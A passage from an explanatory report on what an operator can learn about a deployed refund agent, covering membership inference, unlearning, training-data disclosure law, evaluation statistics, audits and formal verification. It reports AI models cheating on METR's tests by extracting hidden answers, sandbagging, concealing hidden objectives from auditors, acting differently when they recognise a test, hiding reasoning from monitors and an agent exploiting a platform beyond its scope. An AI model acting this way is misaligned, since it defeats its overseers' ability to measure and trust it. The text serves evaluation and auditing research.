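An influence score is therefore an estimate of what retraining would show. Developers can rarely check it for pre-training, since they would have to repeat the run, but the shop can check it for its own fine-tuning. If it suspects that the agent learned to approve late refunds from a group of old chats, it can fine-tune several copies with those chats and several without. It needs several of each because a new seed can change the decisions even when the data stay the same.

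### Guessing whether a document was in the data

Someone who cannot see a model's training data can still try to infer whether it included a particular document, which is called membership inference. Training raises the probability that the model gives to its training text, so in the simplest approach, a document with an unusually high probability may have been in the data. However, a document full of common phrases can also have a high probability, whether or not the model was trained on it.

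Researchers usually report success as the AUC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen training document higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

A fair test of whether a method can detect training documents needs outside documents that resemble them in everything except membership. *CheckMIABench* (2026) took a checkpoint of each Pythia model from step 97,000 of training and compared documents the model had already read with documents due to come later. To check that the two sets were alike, it trained classifiers that saw only the documents, and these did no better than chance. None of the real detection methods had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, although some kinds of document may be easier to detect than the average.

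Stronger methods can do better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used a method that trains many additional models for comparison. On models of up to a billion weights, it beat chance, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Training the comparison models takes a lot of compute, which makes the method hard to use on large models. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.67 for an attack that uses only the outputs of models that interpret video. The best classifier in that paper was right 63% of the time.

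A method that is right 63% of the time gives only weak evidence about any one document. Suppose it is equally accurate for documents inside and outside the training data, and the shop initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer trained on its returns policy. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises this to 0.63 × 0.01 / (0.63 × 0.01 + 0.37 × 0.99), or 1.7%. Results for many documents from one source could add up to better evidence, provided the errors are not all in the same direction. Even a certain answer would show only that the document was in the data, not that it affected the agent's decisions.

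### Why deleting a document does not delete what the model learned

Suppose a customer asks the shop to delete a chat that it used for fine-tuning. Deleting the file does not change the model's weights. The chat changed them slightly during training, and every later step started from the changed weights, so nobody can simply subtract its contribution. The reliable method is to go back to the model from before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without the chat. For pre-training text, the developer would have to repeat weeks or months of computation, and the new model might still learn the same information from another document.

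Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods, known as unlearning. The simplest reverses the usual training step for the text that the model should forget:

θ ← θ + η ∇L_forget(θ)

Some unlearning methods train a model in steps that each make the unwanted text less probable. Other methods change the model's internal activity or add a penalty to preserve its other abilities. The model may then stop giving the unwanted answer but still hold the information behind it. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that current methods suppress knowledge more than they erase it. Its evidence includes models that recovered the forgotten material after fine-tuning on harmless related data. According to *KUDA* (2026), the material can also return when someone stores the weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory. An operator could therefore undo a developer's unlearning by accident.

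Newer methods have not solved this. *BLADE* (2026) compared eight methods on a standard test of unlearning, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how well the model forgot the data and kept its other abilities. In one version of the test, its own method scored 0.97, and simple reversed training scored 0.59. But when the researchers fine-tuned the treated models on the forgotten data for one pass, both BLADE and the runner-up did worse. This test is severe, because even a model that had never seen the data would learn something from that pass. *SoK* also describes models recovering forgotten knowledge after training on different facts, which is stronger evidence that the original knowledge was still there.

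*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's internal activity, which are the directions in which that activity varies most. Further training easily reverses these changes, but changes to the minor components are harder to reverse. A method that targets the minor components reduced the recovery of knowledge about hacking and biology, two of the areas tested, but did not make recovery impossible.

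The shop can avoid much of the problem by keeping information that may change out of its fine-tuning data. If the returns policy and customers' details appear only in documents that the scaffold supplies, a correction or deletion takes effect with the next request. The shop must also delete any copies in the agent's stored notes.

### What developers have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Open-weight models are not exempt. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

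Companies must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, but not the documents that a model receives in use, unless the model learns from them. The required detail depends on the source:

| Source of the data | What the summary must contain |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones |
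| Licensed data | Limited information |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages | The crawlers used, the collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies |
| Users' data | The types of data and the services they came from |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it if they are on the market, otherwise information about them |

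The summary does not have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources, and it gives the amount of data only as one of three broad ranges. The Commission designed it mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The entry on synthetic data may be the most useful to the shop, because a model can pick up traits from the model that generated its training data. The shop could not learn from the summary whether the polite customers in the refund examples were also the punctual ones.

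In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries to provide them, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq adds that businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own systems can complain to the AI Office if the model's developer breaks the rules. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes a Commission consultation on further duties for developers, such as record-keeping and independent audits, but the Commission has not committed to any of them.

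California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, and the summary must address twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The summary may name a dataset and the period of collection, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

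xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025. It argued that the law violates its constitutional rights and destroys trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses, this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November, and Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position. By 28 November, according to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision, so the law remained in force.

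Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of developers, gave them an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The 2025 edition added indicators and assessed some companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time, so the fall does not prove that each developer disclosed less. Some did, however. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies tended to score poorly on data in 2023 and 2024, and that in 2025 they scored poorly on both how they acquired their data and what it contained.

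## What tests show about an agent's capabilities

An operator that can see little of the training data can still set the agent tasks and score the results, but a success proves more than a failure does. If the refund agent once counts the 31 days from 30 January to 2 March correctly, it is able to do so. If it miscounts, it might still have reached the right answer with a clearer instruction or a calculator, so the failure does not prove that it lacks the ability.

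The agent must also have succeeded by using the capability being tested, rather than by chance or by cheating. An agent that approves or refuses at random gets about half of its cases right, and one that finds the answer key can get them all right.

Researchers use the term "elicitation" for efforts to bring out what a model can do, such as writing better prompts, adding tools, changing the scaffold and training the model further. To find out whether the agent can do the shop's work, the shop only has to test it in the scaffold it will use. But to rule out an ability, such as getting round the $500 limit by splitting a refund in two, the shop would have to try hard to elicit it, because dishonest customers will too.

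### The same model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. The score reflects how few actions the agent needs as well as whether it solves the game. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model in two scaffolds, at six settings of reasoning effort:

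| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model must select which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

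Someone who saw only the Standard results might have concluded that much of the test was beyond Astra's abilities. Even at the highest reasoning setting, it scored only 62.7% in the Standard harness. More reasoning did not reliably raise the score either, since Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little.

ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with its own developer's features. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

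### When the agent cheats

METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, had a different problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

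METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate of the time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

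| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The interval is very wide because discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If Sol had not cheated in any attempt, it would have solved anywhere from none to all of the tasks on which it cheated, so the estimate would have fallen between those in the first and last rows. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the published report, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

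The refund shop could make a similar error by checking only whether $80 reached the right customer. An agent that skipped the identity check would pass. The shop should score the steps the agent took as well as the outcome.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the refund agent passes every one of n tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result (pass^k with k = n) is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

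(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For an agent that handles 100,000 requests a day, the rule gives:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

An agent that passes all 1,000 tests could therefore still fail 300 times a day. The true number may be far lower, since 3/n is an upper bound and not an estimate. But an agent that fails 50 times a day, a rate of 0.05%, would pass all 1,000 tests 61% of the time. If one test fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n.

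*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to the shop's scoring, because if the shop notices only half of the agent's failures, the rate of noticed failures is p/2, and the bound on p doubles to 6/n.

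Repeated runs of one case are not independent tests of the agent's work as a whole. Suppose the shop runs 100 cases ten times each. If the case alone determines whether the agent fails, the 1,000 runs count as only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 test cases were gift returns. The exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few cases, gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate for gift returns. If gift returns make up 20% of requests after Christmas, the agent could mishandle 5,200 of them a day. A test with no gift returns gives no bound on how often the agent mishandles them. Likewise, a test of honest requests gives no bound on how often the agent falls for tricks that customers invent later.

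### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how likely an agent is to fail. The agent may pass two cases even though it would fail one once in a hundred runs and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in failure probability to predict failures across far more requests than they test. For each request they test, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If they are looking for one specific reply, they can calculate this from token probabilities. Otherwise, they sample many replies and count how many show the behaviour.

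The more requests there are, the higher the worst elicitation probability among them is likely to be. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of n. They then extend the line to larger n. The statistics of extreme values suggests that the highest scores from many kinds of distribution will fall close to such a line.

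Suppose the shop measures how likely its agent is to approve each of 1,000 invalid refund requests. One request in 100 has an approval probability p above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces −ln p by a third. Extending this trend gives 3.1 for one request in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. Among 100,000 invalid requests, the shop should therefore expect one that the agent would approve about one time in eight, although none in its tests had a probability above a few per cent.

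Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all set-ups for predicting the single worst request, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been wrong by factors of thousands. These errors were mostly in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

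A forecast within a factor of ten is crude, but a developer can use it to judge whether to expect a failure once a week or once in several years. Even a very rare behaviour becomes likely over enough requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that it will occur at least once. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when live requests differ from the test requests, so their method has the same weakness as the 3/n rule.

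### Why a test can be unlike real use

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers have entered the training data. A model that has memorised the answers to 20% of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest scores 68%, which overstates how well it will do on new tasks. An operator can reduce this risk by writing its own test cases and keeping them private.

An agent may also have different tools and permissions in a test than in use. A test with a dummy payment tool that always reports success cannot show whether the agent pays twice after a timeout, but testing with real payments would cause the harm the shop wants to prevent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined how realistic a substitute can be. The researchers replayed the sessions of coding agents at OpenAI while a second language model made up the tools'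 responses. A third model, the judge, then compared the real and simulated versions of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and a read-only network. The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might still notice the difference.

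Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it served a practical need or measured the model's performance. The probability that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real use (the AUC) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. These results show what models can do when asked directly, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

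Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that, in almost all the models tried, adding a note that the prompt was a test greatly reduced how far the models' own values biased their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. The same paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences.

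This makes good results on tests of conduct hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated so openly and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught related incidents, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR might worry more if later models showed far less misbehaviour, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### Predictions that came true

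The best evidence that tests can predict live behaviour comes from forecasts that researchers later checked. Williams and colleagues removed the last reply from recent ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools, and used these rates as forecasts. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before seeing the live results, although the method included an improvement made after the model's release. They also applied the method to three earlier releases, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

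OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often misbehaviours occur in live use. The median error in the forecast rates was a factor of 1.5. When the live rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. On the categories where a comparison was possible, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

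The correlation between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and even a poor forecast can rank them correctly. A stricter test compares the forecasts with the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and were not better overall. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, and these categories matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

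Williams and colleagues' worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live one. With a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

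Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the replayed ones. But OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. To find rarer dangers, a developer still needs red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures.

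Outsiders can use public conversations instead, but the results are less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The shop is in a better position because it can replay its own customers' messages.

Results on one benchmark can also predict results on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimated new models' scores using older models' scores. For eight models from early 2025, the median error was 6 to 12 points when one of a model's scores was known and less than 4 when ten were. These estimates help an operator choose which models to try, but they don't predict how a model will behave with customers.

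### Releasing in stages and watching the results

An operator can also collect evidence after release by limiting how many customers use the changed system at first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending it 5–10% of traffic, watching errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and reversing the change if results get worse. At 100,000 requests a day, 5% over two days is 10,000 requests. If none fails, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03%, a tenth of the bound from 1,000 tests, and the evidence comes from real use. If the failure rate is actually 0.3%, customers encounter about 15 failures a day during the trial, compared with 300 under a full release.

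The bound holds for all customers only if the operator chooses the first ones at random. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations before offering it to ChatGPT subscribers, whose requests may be quite different. Some failures also take longer than two days to appear. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may not complain for weeks.

An operator that releases changes on test results alone may not notice when the tests stop predicting live outcomes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a support agent whose changes score well in tests but no longer resolve more customers' problems. The company would compare old and new versions on live customers only when it was unsure about a change, so it would never see the discrepancy. The paper proposes also running the live comparison on a random sample of the releases the company is confident about.

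Monitoring can show that something has changed without showing why. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored successive batches of a live agent's interviews. The largest shift in quality, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June 2026, seven weeks after the last recorded update. The update might have taken effect slowly, somebody might have made an unrecorded change, or the people interviewed might have been different. The researchers could not tell which from the record of changes, and fourteen batches were too few for the usual test of whether chance explains a shift. An operator that also runs its regression set on a schedule can narrow down the cause. If results on these fixed cases stay the same while live results shift, the cause is probably a change in the requests or the live tools.

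## What inspection of the weights and formal proof can establish

A test shows what an agent does on the requests in the test. The weights also determine its replies to every other request, so reading them, or proving something about them, could reveal failures that no test has triggered. The refund model's two weights are a complete account of what it learned, but nobody can read a language model's weights this way.

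### Reading a model's internal activity

While a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Most inspection tools work on activations, because the weights reveal little until the model applies them to a text. A sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Wang and colleagues found persona features in GPT-4o, approximates the list h as a sum:

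h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d_i is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f_i measures how active it is at this token. There may be millions of features, but the autoencoder uses only a few at a time. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "angry customer".

An active feature need not influence the decision. Suppose "angry customer" is active in most of the refund agent's refusals. Anger might cause refusals, or customers with late requests might simply be angrier. To find out, a researcher can change the activations and let the model continue:

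h′ = h + αd

Here d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. If adding the anger feature while the agent processes a polite, punctual request turns an approval into a refusal, the feature can affect the decision. Setting the feature to zero in real refusals better tests whether it affects decisions in ordinary use. Neither experiment covers what the autoencoder failed to capture, since the sum only approximates h.

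### Written reasoning as partial evidence

People can read the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes without a special tool. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes an example from METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone reading one agent's steps would have known that something was wrong, because the agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were using it, and then carried on.

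Other misbehaviour may leave no such trace. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways written reasoning can differ from the computation behind an answer. The model may justify an answer it reached by other means. The text may also help the computation without describing it, or carry information in a hidden code. Großmann adds that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage concealment.

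The shop can test an explanation by changing the fact it cites. If the agent writes that it refused a refund because delivery was 31 days ago, the shop can change the record to 29 days and run the case several times. If the refusals continue, the stated reason was at best incomplete. This test requires a provider that shows the agent's reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some evaluations of whether written reasoning is faithful, but they use different methods. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of these evaluations, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

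### Audits of models with known secrets

To measure how well inspection works, researchers need models whose hidden traits they already know. In an auditing game, one group trains a trait into a model and another group, which does not know the trait, tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hack rewards and to conceal that objective under questioning. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, which is encouraging, but the result covers only one model with one hidden objective.

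*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including harmless models. The auditors received five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during tests. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes (simple classifiers that read activations), but classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, still fewer than guessing would give on average.

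Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of the sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding abilities. A developer that only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, so the game could be repeated hundreds of times. The researchers made 56 models by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Each copy learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each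 set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
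| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last tool in the table requires access to activations. Tools that used activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment method. On models with the stronger concealment, they lowered it by nearly four points.

Part of the difficulty was using the evidence. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about AI regulation, the investigator identified a hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder also found relevant features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never checked for cheating. Better investigators may therefore learn more from the same tools.

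These percentages probably overstate the auditor's success. An operator given ten guesses must still work out which one is right. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not measure false accusations, which were the main problem for Taylor's auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than traits that develop during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones.

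A clean audit is weak evidence when the detection rate is low. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has some hidden trait, and an audit would find the trait 58% of the time if it were there and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or 4.5%. The models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools. At that rate, a clean audit lowers the chance only from 10% to 8%.

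### What an operator cannot do through an interface

The audits used several kinds of access, and most operators have little of it:

| Access | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Chat messages | Give instructions, ask questions and read the replies |
| Raw text | Begin the model's reply, or let it write the user's next message |
| Token probabilities | See how close a decision was |
| Fine-tuning | Train on a correct example and see whether a hidden ability appears |
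| Weights | Read and change activations, and attempt proofs |

Researchers call an audit black-box if the auditor sees only the model's outputs and white-box if the auditor can examine its internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs are direct evidence of how the actual system behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which is consistent with that access being the minimum.

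The best black-box tools in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues need control over the raw text, so the shop cannot use them if the provider accepts only chat messages. The shop also cannot tell whether a feature caused a refusal, or check a developer's claim about the model's internals. It has to rely on the developer or on an outside auditor the developer gives access to.

### Why no program can check every agent

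An audit can miss a behaviour because nobody tried the right input, whereas a proof covers every input within its scope. However, Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, implies that no program can read an agent's code and weights and correctly report, for every agent, whether it is safe.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether its behaviour has a given property. By Rice's theorem, no such algorithm exists for any non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem concerns what programs do, however their code is written.

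The argument is short. Suppose a verifier could tell, for every program, whether it ever pays an invalid refund. Take any other program M, which handles no money, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M until it finishes.
2. Pay an invalid refund.

The new program pays the refund only if M finishes, so the verifier's answer would reveal whether M ever finishes. Determining this for every M is known as the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) sketches a similar reduction for AI models. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it still allows a proof that one particular program is safe.

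Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a fixed network with bounded input. Such a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, and the number of possible inputs is finite, so a computer could in principle try them all. There are far too many to try in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token messages. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe to finish.

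Rice's theorem comes closer to applying to an agent, because the agent's scaffold runs the model repeatedly and may let it store notes and read them back. With suitable weights and no limit on steps or memory, such a system could carry out any computation, and the theorem would apply. Real computers have finite memory, but even one megabyte of notes has 2^8,000,000 possible states. If the shop limits the agent to 50 steps and a fixed amount of text, the number of cases is again finite, but still far too large to check them all.

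*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) found a similar divide for transformer encoders, relatives of the networks in language models. The problem is to determine whether any input makes the encoder accept. No algorithm can always do this for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. An algorithm can do it if the encoder's numbers have a fixed width, as on a real computer, but some versions of the problem remain extremely hard.

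### Why a finite network is still hard to check

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is therefore either off, and outputs 0, or on, and passes z on unchanged. If someone knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula that standard methods can check quickly. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off units.

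Such a network can contain a logic puzzle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that work like this. Suppose the variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes", and one condition of the puzzle is "x₁, or not x₂, or x₃". The unit

max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 if the values break the condition and 0 if they meet it. The network has one such unit for each condition, plus others that reject values between 0 and 1. An input for which no condition is broken is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that can tell whether such an input exists has solved it.

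Puzzles of this kind, called 3-SAT, are NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large case, and such a method would also make it possible to solve many other hard problems quickly. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete too. Großmann points out that such results concern the worst case, so many individual networks may be much easier to verify.

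### What current verifiers can prove

Practical verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose a refund model scores every punctual request as

s = 0.6 + max(0, t) − t

where t is the politeness of the message, from 0 to 1, and a positive score means approval. The score is always 0.6, because the last two terms cancel, but a simple verifier treats them separately. The smallest value of max(0, t) is 0 and the largest value of t is 1, so it can guarantee only that s is at least −0.4, which proves nothing. If it splits the range at t = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.1 for the less polite half and 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1 for the more polite half. Both are positive, so the verifier has proved that tone never leads to a refusal. The best tools use tighter bounds than these, but they also split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

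The 2026 competition shows how far this method reaches. The table gives some of its problem sets:

| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence encodings gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to turn meets given rules over a range of flight situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
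| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. These were selected problems, and the networks were often simplified. The vision transformers, for instance, had only two or three layers, and their designers replaced an operation that is hard to analyse. Llama 3.3 70B has about a million times as many weights as these transformers.

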